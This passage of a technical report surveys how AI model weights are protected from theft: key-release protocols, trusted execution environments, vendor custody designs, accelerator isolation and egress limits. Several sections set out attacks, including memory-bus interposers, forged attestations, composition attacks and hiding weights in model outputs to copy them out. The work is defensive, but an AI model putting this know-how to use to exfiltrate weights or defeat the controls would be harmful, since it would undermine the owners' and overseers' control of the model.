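With ordinary encryption, anyone who knows the key can read the weights, including someone who steals an engineer's copy. Under this protocol, no person needs to know the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that decryption instead depends on authorisation under the KMS's policy, which can require a particular measurement.

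In the running example, this stops an operator who has only the load permission from copying the weights by loading them onto a machine whose memory they can read. The operator can still choose any machine, but the KMS releases the key only if that machine runs the approved software in a genuine TEE.

The approved software may still be unsafe. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, an executive at the confidential computing company OPAQUE, points out that if the approved application has a function that exports the weights, attestation does not remove it. Attestation does not remove flaws in the serving runtime either.

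Like a storage broker, the KMS checks only the loading of the weights. After a single key release, a model that completes 50 steps per second can run about 30 million batches in a week without involving the KMS again.

Checking how the weights are used after the key is released requires something like a process that holds the decrypted weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the company's work on such a component, a small loader that runs in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the weights and presents itself to the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". Most of the inference server stays outside that virtual machine, so it can change often without affecting the secrecy of the weights. The loader runs only programs signed by a build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

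This design lets the loader check each program the server submits. Anthropic also suggested that the loader might one day require a safety classifier's signature before running the model, which would apply the check to individual requests. In June 2025 the company described the work as early and did not commit to releasing a product. It also planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, because the technology for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator was not yet well established.

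### Three places for the key management service

Whoever controls the KMS may be able to get the data key without running the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to host the KMS.

| Where the KMS runs | What the owner has to assume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The provider is honest, and nobody takes over the owner's cloud account | Little to build, since some services already check attestations |
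| A machine that the owner controls | The owner can secure that machine and its administrators | Protecting the keys and the connection, and checking attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The TEE hardware and the KMS program both work | Keeping the key when the TEE shuts down |

The cloud provider's key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option, but it offers weak protection against the provider itself, which has physical and network access to it. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can also edit the release policy. This option suits an owner who mainly fears outsiders and other customers of the same cloud.

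An owner who runs the KMS elsewhere no longer depends on the cloud provider's honesty, although the owner's administrators could still misuse the KMS. The owner also has to write or buy the code that checks attestations, which is difficult to get right because each manufacturer has its own format and certificates. A mistake in this code can let any program obtain the key.

If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the TEE can generate the key and never release it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as requiring this option. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key disappears when they shut down. The KMS can run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory, but this complicates the engineering. If the last running copy of the KMS failed, nobody could decrypt the weights, so the owner would need several copies or another protected way to recover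 the model.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline until a machine has to load the weights. If each machine restarts once a week, the KMS may be needed for only a few seconds per machine, which leaves an attacker little time to send it requests. But a machine that crashes at night may stay down until somebody reconnects the KMS.

Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by independent parties who would check the trusted code themselves. A customer or model owner would then not have to rely on the serving company's claims about what code is running.

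### NVIDIA's design for a customer's own machines

Some customers want to run a proprietary model on their own premises so that their data never leaves. The developer then has to give the weights to a customer who owns the hardware and can replace any software on it. NVIDIA published a reference architecture for this situation that includes other companies' components. The *Introduction* to the design calls it "proven" and claims the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights.

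The developer builds and signs a virtual machine image, encrypts the weights and sets the policy for releasing the key. The customer's operator launches the image. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier sends a nonce, and software in the virtual machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the guest software. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware and GPUs in an unapproved state. A key broker then checks the verifier's result and the requester's identity before releasing the key.

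The evidence about the processor and the GPU has to refer to the same machine. Otherwise an attacker might combine a report from a genuine confidential virtual machine with a report from a GPU in another machine. Fortanix, which supplies the attestation and key management for NVIDIA's example implementation, says its product checks both reports and issues a single certificate that binds them.

The image contains the inference server, the attestation software and a few other necessary parts, and remote login is disabled. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that a change to the kernel, the drivers, the inference server or any relevant setting alters the measurement. The KMS then withholds the production key until someone approves the new measurement. This prevents the customer from secretly modifying the server, but it also delays security updates. The fixes for the vLLM flaws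 described earlier came in four versions, so a developer who applied each one on release would have had to approve four new images.

The design puts the whole serving runtime inside the TEE. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* lists vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton inference server among the options, and requires every component that can read the weights to be inside the measured boundary. The design is simpler for developers than Anthropic's loader because they can keep using existing software, but it leaves the runtime in the trusted computing base.

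NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the design protects against a host administrator who reads memory or a thief who copies the disk, but not against vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels or physical attacks. Physical attacks are a particularly important exclusion on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the machine.

The location of the KMS is another weak point. In NVIDIA's flow, the developer uploads the keys to an on-premises KMS. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that the developer controls the key policy while the customer controls the infrastructure. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the model owner controls a KMS protected only by software rules, they are technically able to decrypt the weights. A hardware security module would make this harder. A developer considering the design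 should therefore find out who administers the KMS and what hardware protects its keys.

The published validation is limited. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists four results: the virtual machine starts, attestation succeeds, the broker releases a test key and the server answers requests. These results show that the system works when everyone follows the rules. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* adds tests for refusals, such as launching an altered image or using a GPU outside its confidential mode, but gives only the expected results of these tests.

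The example server's eight GPUs had about 816 GB (760 GiB) of memory in total, so the 1 TB model would not fit, even before allowing for the KV cache. The architecture also supports larger GPUs, so this limit applies only to the tested server.

Some evidence of commercial use exists, but it comes from the vendor. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that the voice AI company Deepgram uses it with Fortanix. Independent assessment is more limited. The security company CENSUS examined attestation for Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs on early-access Google Cloud machines, which covers some of the same components but not NVIDIA's complete design on hardware that a customer controls.

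### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE shares NVIDIA's aim but has published a format and a set of rules instead of a complete system. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest as a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. The specification has not reached version 1.0. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, so his account is the company's own.

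The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and states the conditions for using them. Two parties sign it: the builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker. The broker releases the key only if all of these conditions hold:

- The manifest is one that the broker already trusts.
- The evidence from the machine includes the single-use challenge that the broker has just sent.
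- The signatures on the evidence lead back to trusted platform keys, and nobody has revoked the certificates.
- The measurement of the serving software is on the manifest's approved list.
- The evidence covers the GPU, if the manifest requires it.

The broker then encrypts the key so that only the software that supplied the evidence can read it. The broker must know in advance which manifest to accept, because an attacker could write a manifest that approves malicious software and validly sign it with their own keys.

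Permission also expires unless the serving software renews it at set intervals. If a renewal fails, the specification requires the software to stop serving and wipe its key. The builder can therefore withdraw permission by having the broker refuse the next renewal.

The two signatures prevent either party from writing a valid manifest alone. They don't by themselves stop a dishonest custodian who can read the broker's memory, a problem that NVIDIA's KMS also has. This problem matters most if the custodian is the customer or a company the customer controls.

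The public test suite has 91 checks at four levels, with 32 on manifest signatures, 37 on the release decision, 12 on custody while the model runs, and 10 on models derived from other models. Siddique reports that the software kit passed all 91 and describes this as a self-test, not independent certification. The checks use made-up certificates for the processor evidence and don't verify any GPU signatures.

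OPAQUE says it also ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. According to Help Net Security, the company says two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds help outsiders confirm that a published package matches its source code, but they are not evidence about the hardware.

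The public demonstration tests much less. The broker and the serving software run in one ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique ran it with two requests. The broker released the key to software with the approved measurement and refused it to software with a different one. This demonstrates that the code compares measurements correctly. The demonstration loads no weights and leaves these parts untested:

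- whether a real TEE keeps the weights secret from the host
- whether the encrypted reply reaches only the right machine
- whether the code verifies GPU evidence correctly
- whether the serving software really clears its memory when permission expires

Nobody outside OPAQUE appears to have published a test of the standard on real hardware, so for now it is best regarded as a plausible protocol with working reference code.

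### What an owner can still withdraw

Revocation means withdrawing a permission after granting it. How much an owner can withdraw depends on where the weights and the key already are.

| Situation | What the owner can do | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A machine has the encrypted weights but not the key | Refuse to release the key | The KMS and its rules |
| The model is running and must renew its permission | Refuse the renewal | The software in the TEE and its clock |
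| The model is running and need not renew | Ask the operator to shut it down | The operator's cooperation |
| Someone has the readable weights, or the encrypted weights and the data key | Nothing technical | – |

NVIDIA's tests include a case where the developer disables a model key, and the expected result is that decryption fails when the machine starts up. Disabling the key does not by itself stop a model that is already running, because that model has already been decrypted. If the model runs on a customer's premises, the developer may have to rely on the contract until the next restart.

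The Weight Custody Manifest controls models that are already running by requiring them to renew their permission to continue. This works better than sending an order to stop, because the customer controls the network and could block the order, whereas blocking the network would also prevent renewal.

A longer renewal interval makes broker outages less disruptive but revocation slower. If the interval is one hour, a model may keep running for almost an hour after the owner withdraws permission, and if the broker goes down for an hour, every machine that depends on it has to stop. For the 1 TB model, each machine might then need about nine minutes to restart, based on the loading times for Ling-2.6-1T.

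The software also has to overwrite the decrypted weights in accelerator memory, because wiping the data key does not erase them. Overwriting should take less than a second at current memory speeds, so the hard part is making sure that it happens. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the memory is clear.

The software also needs a clock that the customer cannot control, or the customer could slow the clock and postpone the deadline. A customer might also pause the virtual machine. The model could not answer questions during the pause, but the weights would remain in memory, and the software could not enforce the deadline until it ran again. An attacker who had taken over the software inside the TEE could ignore the deadline and copy the weights.

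Encrypted copies are easier to deal with if the data key has never leaked. If the owner destroys the key that wraps the data key, and all its backups, even a complete copy of the encrypted files should become useless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a long-term risk they call "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a thief stores the encrypted weights and waits for someone to break into the KMS or find a weakness in the cipher. Destroying the wrapping key removes the KMS risk but not the risk from a broken cipher.

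An owner with several customers should encrypt each customer's copy with a different data key and wrap each data key with a different KMS key. The owner can then cut off one customer without affecting the others, and a leak of one data key does not unlock the other copies. Anyone who has both the leaked key and the matching file can still decrypt the whole model, because every copy contains the same weights.

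Encrypting the 1 TB again with a new key after a leak doesn't protect files that somebody has already taken, because the old key still opens them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that developers who publish their weights cannot rescind access, and neither can an owner once an outsider has readable weights.

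## Isolating weights inside the accelerator, and attacks on the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host protects the weights only while they are in the host's memory. Accelerators, which have their own memory and firmware, do the model's arithmetic. In the running example, each of eight GPUs receives 125 GB of weights over PCIe, the link between a host and its devices. If that link is unencrypted, someone who taps it can record the weights as the model loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an accelerator's debugging features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, could defeat the host's protection.

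GPUs that share a model also exchange partial results at every step, over a fast interconnect such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Enough of these results could reveal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their design, so any model too large for one accelerator needs additional protection.

### Three ways to include the accelerator

The simplest design connects an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the host. Either the hardware reserves the accelerator for the processor cores the TEE uses, or the TEE is a whole virtual machine with exclusive use of the accelerator. Either way, the weights cross PCIe unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight" and add that the accelerator still needs isolated memory and must have its debugging tools disabled.

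Another arrangement uses two TEEs, one on the host and one on the accelerator, with an encrypted channel between them. Software in the host's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them over the channel. Someone tapping the link would get only encrypted data. But the weights are readable inside both TEEs, so a flaw in either can expose them.

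In the third arrangement, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. The key management service (KMS) checks an attestation from the accelerator and encrypts the data key so that no other device can read it. The host only forwards encrypted files and needs no TEE.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are readable | Trusted computing base for their secrecy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host TEE with an ordinary accelerator | Host TEE, link, accelerator | Processor, software in the TEE, the mechanism that reserves the accelerator, the accelerator and its firmware, physical security of the link | Design option |
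| Two TEEs and an encrypted channel | Host TEE, accelerator | Processor, software in the host TEE, the accelerator and its firmware | Commercial |
| Accelerator alone | Accelerator | The accelerator and its firmware | Research prototype |

All three also depend on the KMS and its rules.

### NVIDIA's protections on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA offers the two-TEE arrangement on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and on its newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300. The host's TEE is a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

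The GPU starts outside that virtual machine's protection. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system for proving properties of AI models on an Intel processor and an H100. To bring the GPU inside that protection, the system's hypervisor assigns it to the virtual machine, which must then obtain signed evidence that the GPU has the expected configuration. According to NVIDIA, each Blackwell GPU signs this evidence with a private key that the factory fuses into the chip and that no software can read.

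After that, the driver encrypts everything it sends. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that encrypted data passes through buffers in memory that the host can read, and that commands to the GPU travel over an encrypted channel. The GPU also disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers, because both could leak information. On servers with B200 or B300 GPUs, the protection covers up to eight GPUs and includes NVLink encryption.

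The confidential virtual machine still contains the driver and, in NVIDIA's reference architecture, the whole serving runtime, so a flaw in either can expose the weights.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises inference at "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. It tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs with 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average loss of 3.9 percent. Only two combinations reached 98 percent, so about 96 percent is a fairer summary.

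Asad and Grunseid provide a check from outside NVIDIA. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits if this technology looks cheap, but they publish results that are unflattering as well as good ones. They ran each test twice on the same eight-GPU B200 server, once with the protection on and once with it off:

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
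| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard SGLang without tuning | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Untuned software loses so much speed mainly because of how the host sends work to the GPU. The encrypted command channel increases the time to submit each small program from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, the host submitted 181 programs per step, and the protection made each step 2.4 times slower. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as one unit cut the slowdown to 4 percent.

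Encrypting NVLink adds overhead that tuning can't remove, because it grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange. Encryption therefore slows training more than inference, and spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs is wasteful. The 229-billion-parameter model ran almost as fast on four GPUs as on eight, with about half the slowdown from encryption.

The 1 TB model would fit on such a server, since eight B200 GPUs have about 1,464 GB of usable memory. Encrypted transfers to each GPU run at about 10 GB per second, so sending each one its 125 GB share would take about 12.5 seconds. By comparison, Ling-2.6-1T, a model of similar size, took 495 seconds to load from disk.

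These figures are for one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, start-up or transfers between servers, and they did not test whether the protection is secure. They also found that such measurements easily go wrong. An early run showed a 16 percent loss for a workload whose real loss was 2 percent, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Still, the two sets of results agree well enough to conclude that performance is no longer a strong reason to serve a large model without this protection, provided someone tunes the software.

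### What the SL5 Standard asks of an accelerator

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published as version 0.1 in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including new accelerator hardware. The requirements below apply to accelerators in a Weight Enclave, the isolated network zone that holds the protected weights.

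| Requirement | What the accelerator must do | Blackwell, according to the draft and NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Block the host from sensitive memory, under rules that the host cannot override | Depends on the host's TEE |
| Signed code | Check the signature on all code before running it, including each small program for the model's arithmetic | Depends on the host's TEE |
| Encrypted interconnects | Encrypt all data sent to other accelerators | Available for up to eight GPUs |
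| Tamper protection | Detect physical attacks wherever data is unencrypted, and respond, for example by erasing it | Physical attacks are outside the threat model |
| Identity and attestation | Prove its identity and firmware with a key from manufacture that the host cannot access | Has a fused signing key |

The draft also requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and to finish encrypting its results before it restores that access. On Blackwell, isolation and code checks are only as good as the TEE on the host, so an attacker who breaks the host processor's protection also defeats much of the GPU's.

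Owners can't add these features to finished chips. Under the draft, AI companies should therefore negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, then test a sample on delivery to confirm that the host cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The group wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but says it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

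### When approved operations combine into a leak

Signing every program that runs on the accelerator does not by itself protect the weights, because the host usually decides the order in which the programs run and the memory they use. Suppose the model needs one approved program that copies data between parts of the accelerator's memory and another that sends finished answers to the host. If the host could make the first program copy weights to the place where answers normally go, the second would send the weights to the host, even though both programs had valid signatures and worked as designed.

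Reviewers can't check every combination of approved programs. With 100 approved programs, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ sequences of ten, before counting the different data each program could receive. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found a similar problem with access rights, proving that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a sequence of permitted commands could leak a right.

Thiergart and colleagues call these "composition attacks" and write in their draft that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent them. The researchers consider two remedies promising. Firmware can check that the programs run in an approved order, or the owner can allow only larger programs that reviewers have checked as a whole.

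### Checking the order of tasks: Ascend-CC

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built a prototype that checks the order of tasks on an existing AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A. They changed its firmware and supporting software but not the hardware. The host has no TEE and may be entirely under an attacker's control. A request proceeds as follows:

1. The model owner and the customer each agree on a secret key with the accelerator, after checking that it runs the right firmware. The host copies the encrypted weights, programs and customer data into the accelerator's memory, along with a list of tasks.
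2. When the host gives the command to run, the firmware removes the host's access to that memory, including the list of tasks.
3. The firmware checks the tasks against the sequence that the model owner approved. If they differ, it stops.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights and the customer's data and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer with the customer's key and only then lets the host read the memory that holds it.

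The check in step 3 uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the right secret key can compute. If the model's programs are b₁ to bₙ, in order, and K is the key that the model owner shares with the accelerator, the owner computes

B = MAC(K; b₁, b₂, …, bₙ).

The accelerator repeats the computation on the programs waiting to run. If the host has added, removed or reordered any program, the two values won't match. The host can't compute a new value for its own sequence, because it doesn't have K. The customer's software separately authenticates B and the memory addresses the programs will run from.

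The host loses access in step 2, before the check, so it can't swap the tasks afterwards. Watson's attacks on system-call wrappers succeeded because programs could change a request after it was checked but before it was executed. The firmware also records which parts of memory hold inputs and which hold outputs, so the host can't retrieve the weights by giving their location as that of an output.

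The added delay was small for realistic models. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, it was 0.91 percent for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 percent for one with 8 billion. For the smaller model, the delay rose to 16 percent with very short inputs, and loading took 50 to 71 percent longer.

The prototype falls well short of the running example. Each chip has 32 GB of memory, so 1 TB of weights would need at least 32 chips, and Dhar and colleagues tested models with only up to 13 billion parameters. They processed one request at a time, whereas a commercial service batches many requests. Their security analysis is informal and excludes side channels.

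Even if the accelerator is the only trusted hardware, the trusted computing base also includes the software it runs: a minimal Linux kernel, a task scheduler, a memory manager and encryption code. A mistake in any of these could expose the weights. Dhar and colleagues argue that even someone with physical access learns nothing, because all data entering or leaving the chip is encrypted. This encryption protects against taps on the links but not against an attack on the chip itself, where the weights are readable, so the SL5 draft calls for tamper protection.

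### Allowing only programs checked as a whole

An accelerator kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Engineers often fuse several kernels into one so that intermediate results never return to general memory, which makes the model faster. An owner could use the same technique for security. If the only approved program takes a batch of tokens, runs the complete model and returns one new token per request, the host has no smaller steps to rearrange.

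Reviewers would then have to check that this program never returns weights, whatever its input, and that repeated calls to it are also safe. The "run batch" operation in the earlier sketch of a weight-holding process is an interface of this type.

The main advantage of this approach over Ascend-CC is that the manufacturer doesn't have to change its firmware. However, according to the draft, it may make the AI company's software more complex. A real service needs versions for different batch sizes and for models that span several accelerators, and each new optimisation requires another review.

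Submitting a whole step at once also removes most of the overhead of NVIDIA's encrypted command channel, so the goals of security and speed align to some extent. But the recorded sequences that Asad and Grunseid used are not a security control by themselves, because the host's software assembles them and could assemble a different one. To prevent that, something outside the host's control has to approve the finished sequence. Anthropic's proposed loader, which runs only programs signed by a build server, could do this if the server signed whole sequences and not just their parts.

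Neither remedy suits every use of a model. An owner can approve ordinary inference in advance because it repeats nearly the same calculation, but interpretability research is more open-ended. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether these mechanisms are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research as well as inference.

### Attacks through the memory bus

In 2025, several research groups defeated commercial TEEs by placing a small device, called an interposer, between a server's memory and its motherboard. The interposer gives an attacker access to the encrypted traffic between the processor and the memory. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, published in the autumn, worked against servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks affected its SGX technology on third-generation Xeon processors.

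*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2025, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and describes attacks on recent Intel and AMD processors. These processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine that was fully up to date according to Intel's own checks. On AMD's newest generation, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

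The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs physical access and control of the host's operating system. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

Chuang and colleagues also used the attack to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection without breaking the GPU. SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could pass off an ordinary program as a genuine confidential virtual machine. They then presented a real GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The combined evidence passed NVIDIA's checks while the work ran unprotected. They demonstrated this on two applications that used a third-party toolkit,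 so other services may have additional checks that would detect the attack.

Intel responded that its technology still does not promise protection against such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

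AMD responded to BadRAM, an attack that made two memory addresses refer to the same location. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, current firmware checks for this at start-up and reports in the attestation that it has done so. A KMS can therefore refuse machines that have not completed the check. The check does not stop someone from observing the memory bus.

### Whether the promise covered these attacks

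The manufacturers' documents consistently exclude physical attacks, and the researchers don't dispute this. But the exclusion is a problem for anyone who uses a TEE because they distrust the company running the machine. The same primer points out that a cloud company usually operates both the hypervisor and the building. Users who rely on a TEE to protect them from the company's hypervisor must therefore still trust the company not to attack the hardware physically.

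How much this matters depends on where the server is. In a developer's own guarded data centre, an attacker would need an insider or a break-in, and other controls can address both. A customer hosting the server on their own premises already has the machine, the administrator's password and plenty of time. There, a TEE without physical protection mainly defends against outsiders and careless staff, and does little against a determined customer.

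It also limits which security level an owner can claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's recommendations as requiring any TEE that protects weights at SL4 or SL5 to include protection against physical attacks. The commercial TEEs described here do not meet that standard on their own. The SL5 draft partly compensates with requirements for the facility. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and accelerators that handle protected models must be in shielded racks that contain electromagnetic signals.

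### A software attack that the promise did cover

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe an attack that needs no physical access. It works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the company's current technology for confidential virtual machines. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which remote management tools often allow. A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker in that position, so AMD's promise of protection covers this attack.

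The attack recovers the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD designed those keys to survive a flaw in old firmware. The chip starts from the root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Each firmware version gets the value for its own number. An attacker who breaks version 5 can compute the values for versions 4 and below, but can't run the hash function backwards to get the value for version 6. Updating the firmware should therefore restore trust in the chip. But whoever has s₂₅₅ can compute every value in the chain and forge an attestation for any version, including the latest.

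Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first part, asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, and issued a security brief. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan, and later generations may not share its flaws. An owner can refuse to release keys to Milan processors, but this excludes hardware that still works.

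### What a leaked attestation key does to key release

The key-release protocol depends on the KMS distinguishing approved software in a TEE from any other program. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that contains the approved measurement and the attacker's own public key. The signature and measurement both pass the KMS's checks, so the KMS encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key. If the attacker also has the encrypted files, they can then decrypt the whole 1 TB model on an ordinary computer.

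The usual safeguards all fail at once. A nonce proves only that a statement is new, and the attacker can sign new ones. GPU evidence helps little if the software that links it to the host is fictitious. The owner may not notice anything, because the KMS log records a normal release to an approved machine.

If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel or AMD machine with the right measurement, an attacker can buy a single server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate the owner's data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that, in response, some operators check that a machine is in a known, secure location, or release keys only to processors on a list. A list is practical for the running example because it needs to include only the few processors in the server that holds the eight GPUs. The attacker then has to compromise one of those processors, which is much harder than buying another.

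If only the accelerator could decrypt the weights, this protocol would no longer rely on the host processor's attestation key, so attackers could no longer use TEE.fail to get the data key. A leaked accelerator key would still expose the data key, however, so the SL5 draft calls for keeping the accelerator key in separate, tamper-protected storage.

Once the owner learns of a leak, the KMS can reject the affected chip's certificate, but this only prevents further releases.

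## Limiting what leaves through authorised outputs

A mediating layer can close every other path to the weights, but it has to let the model's answers out, because customers pay for them. An attacker who controls the software that produces the answers could alter them to carry pieces of the weights to an accomplice outside, and this would look like ordinary use at the gateway. A useful model's answers always depend on its weights, so the defences at this point limit how much data leaves and how much of that data an attacker can choose.

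A competitor can also collect a model's ordinary answers and train another model to imitate it, without obtaining any weights. Measures that slow the theft of weights do little against this.

### What a Weight Enclave lets out

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system with direct access to protected weights inside a Weight Enclave, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. These systems run as little software as possible, all of it signed. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no network connection to any other enclave. A larger network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world. Less sensitive models run in this outer network, and AI models carry out research experiments there in confined environments.

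Approved code and requests to the model go into the enclave, and answers come out. Hardware restricts how many bytes can leave each second. An attacker who took over the enclave's computers could raise a limit set in software, but a hardware limit should hold even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft. The draft also recommends traffic analysis and monitoring for hidden data, with the hardware limit as the fallback.

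This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they are not, the owner needs other controls, according to the draft. The owner could also reduce the amount of output by having the enclave remove the model's reasoning from answers, combine many results into a summary, or release only the plan for an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out.

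The assumption is fairly safe for the organisation the draft describes, an AI company whose models do research internally. The outer network has no publicly accessible systems, so the customer in the running example could not reach a model inside it. Answering a few hundred researchers takes far less bandwidth than answering millions of customers. The draft does not specify the limit, which is to be set according to the size of the model and the attackers the owner expects.

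Larger transfers must be moved on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites, or require very different methods, such as exchanging updates by disk once a day. The disks also bypass the limit, so the secrecy of any weights on them depends on the encryption keys and on the people who approve and carry the disks.

### How long a copy would take

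Rinberg, a researcher who works on this problem, credits the idea of limiting uploads to an earlier post by Ryan Greenblatt, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The arithmetic is simple:

minimum time to copy = S / (r × f),

where S is the size of the weights after compression, r is the outbound rate and f is the fraction of that rate that an attacker can use. For the 1 TB model, the formula gives these times:

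| Outbound limit | Full size, whole rate | Compressed to a quarter, whole rate | Full size, 1 percent of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 93 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 25 years |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 250 years |

Compression is the first weakness. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves S, and engineers often do this to run models on cheaper hardware. Two bits would quarter S but usually do more damage to the model. A thief can use methods too slow or too crude for a commercial service, because they need to decompress the weights only once and can then train the model further to repair some of the damage. The owner should therefore set S to the size of the smallest version worth stealing. If a thief could compress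 the model sixteenfold, copying it out at 1 megabit per second would take less than six days instead of 93.

The second weakness is that heavy traffic requires a high limit. In the earlier example of a weight-holding process, one machine returned 64 tokens per batch at four bytes each. At 50 batches per second, that is 12.8 kilobytes per second, or about 100 kilobits per second, which is almost within the slowest limit in the table. But a company with a thousand such machines needs about 100 megabits per second for its answers, and at that rate an attacker could send out the whole model in less than a day.

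The rate in the formula has to be the total for all the machines that serve the model. Spreading the traffic over separate links does not help, because every machine has the same weights and an attacker who controls many of them could send a different piece through each.

RAND's yearly limit for researchers who run their own code is much stricter, at 10 GB for the 1 TB model. This averages about 80 tokens per second, which could suit a small research group but not a public service.

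An output limit high enough to let through a large service's answers therefore delays an attacker by only hours. To gain more time without cutting off customers, the owner has to reduce f, the share of the traffic that an attacker can use.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic announced what it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and the security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed. It also found that, to develop the controls, it had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

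This measure is more modest than the hardware limit in the SL5 draft. The announcement gives no rate and does not explain how the controls apply to answers sent to customers, which are the hardest traffic to restrict. Anthropic's accompanying report lists the controls among its defences against non-state attackers, while the SL5 draft is meant to stop the most capable states.

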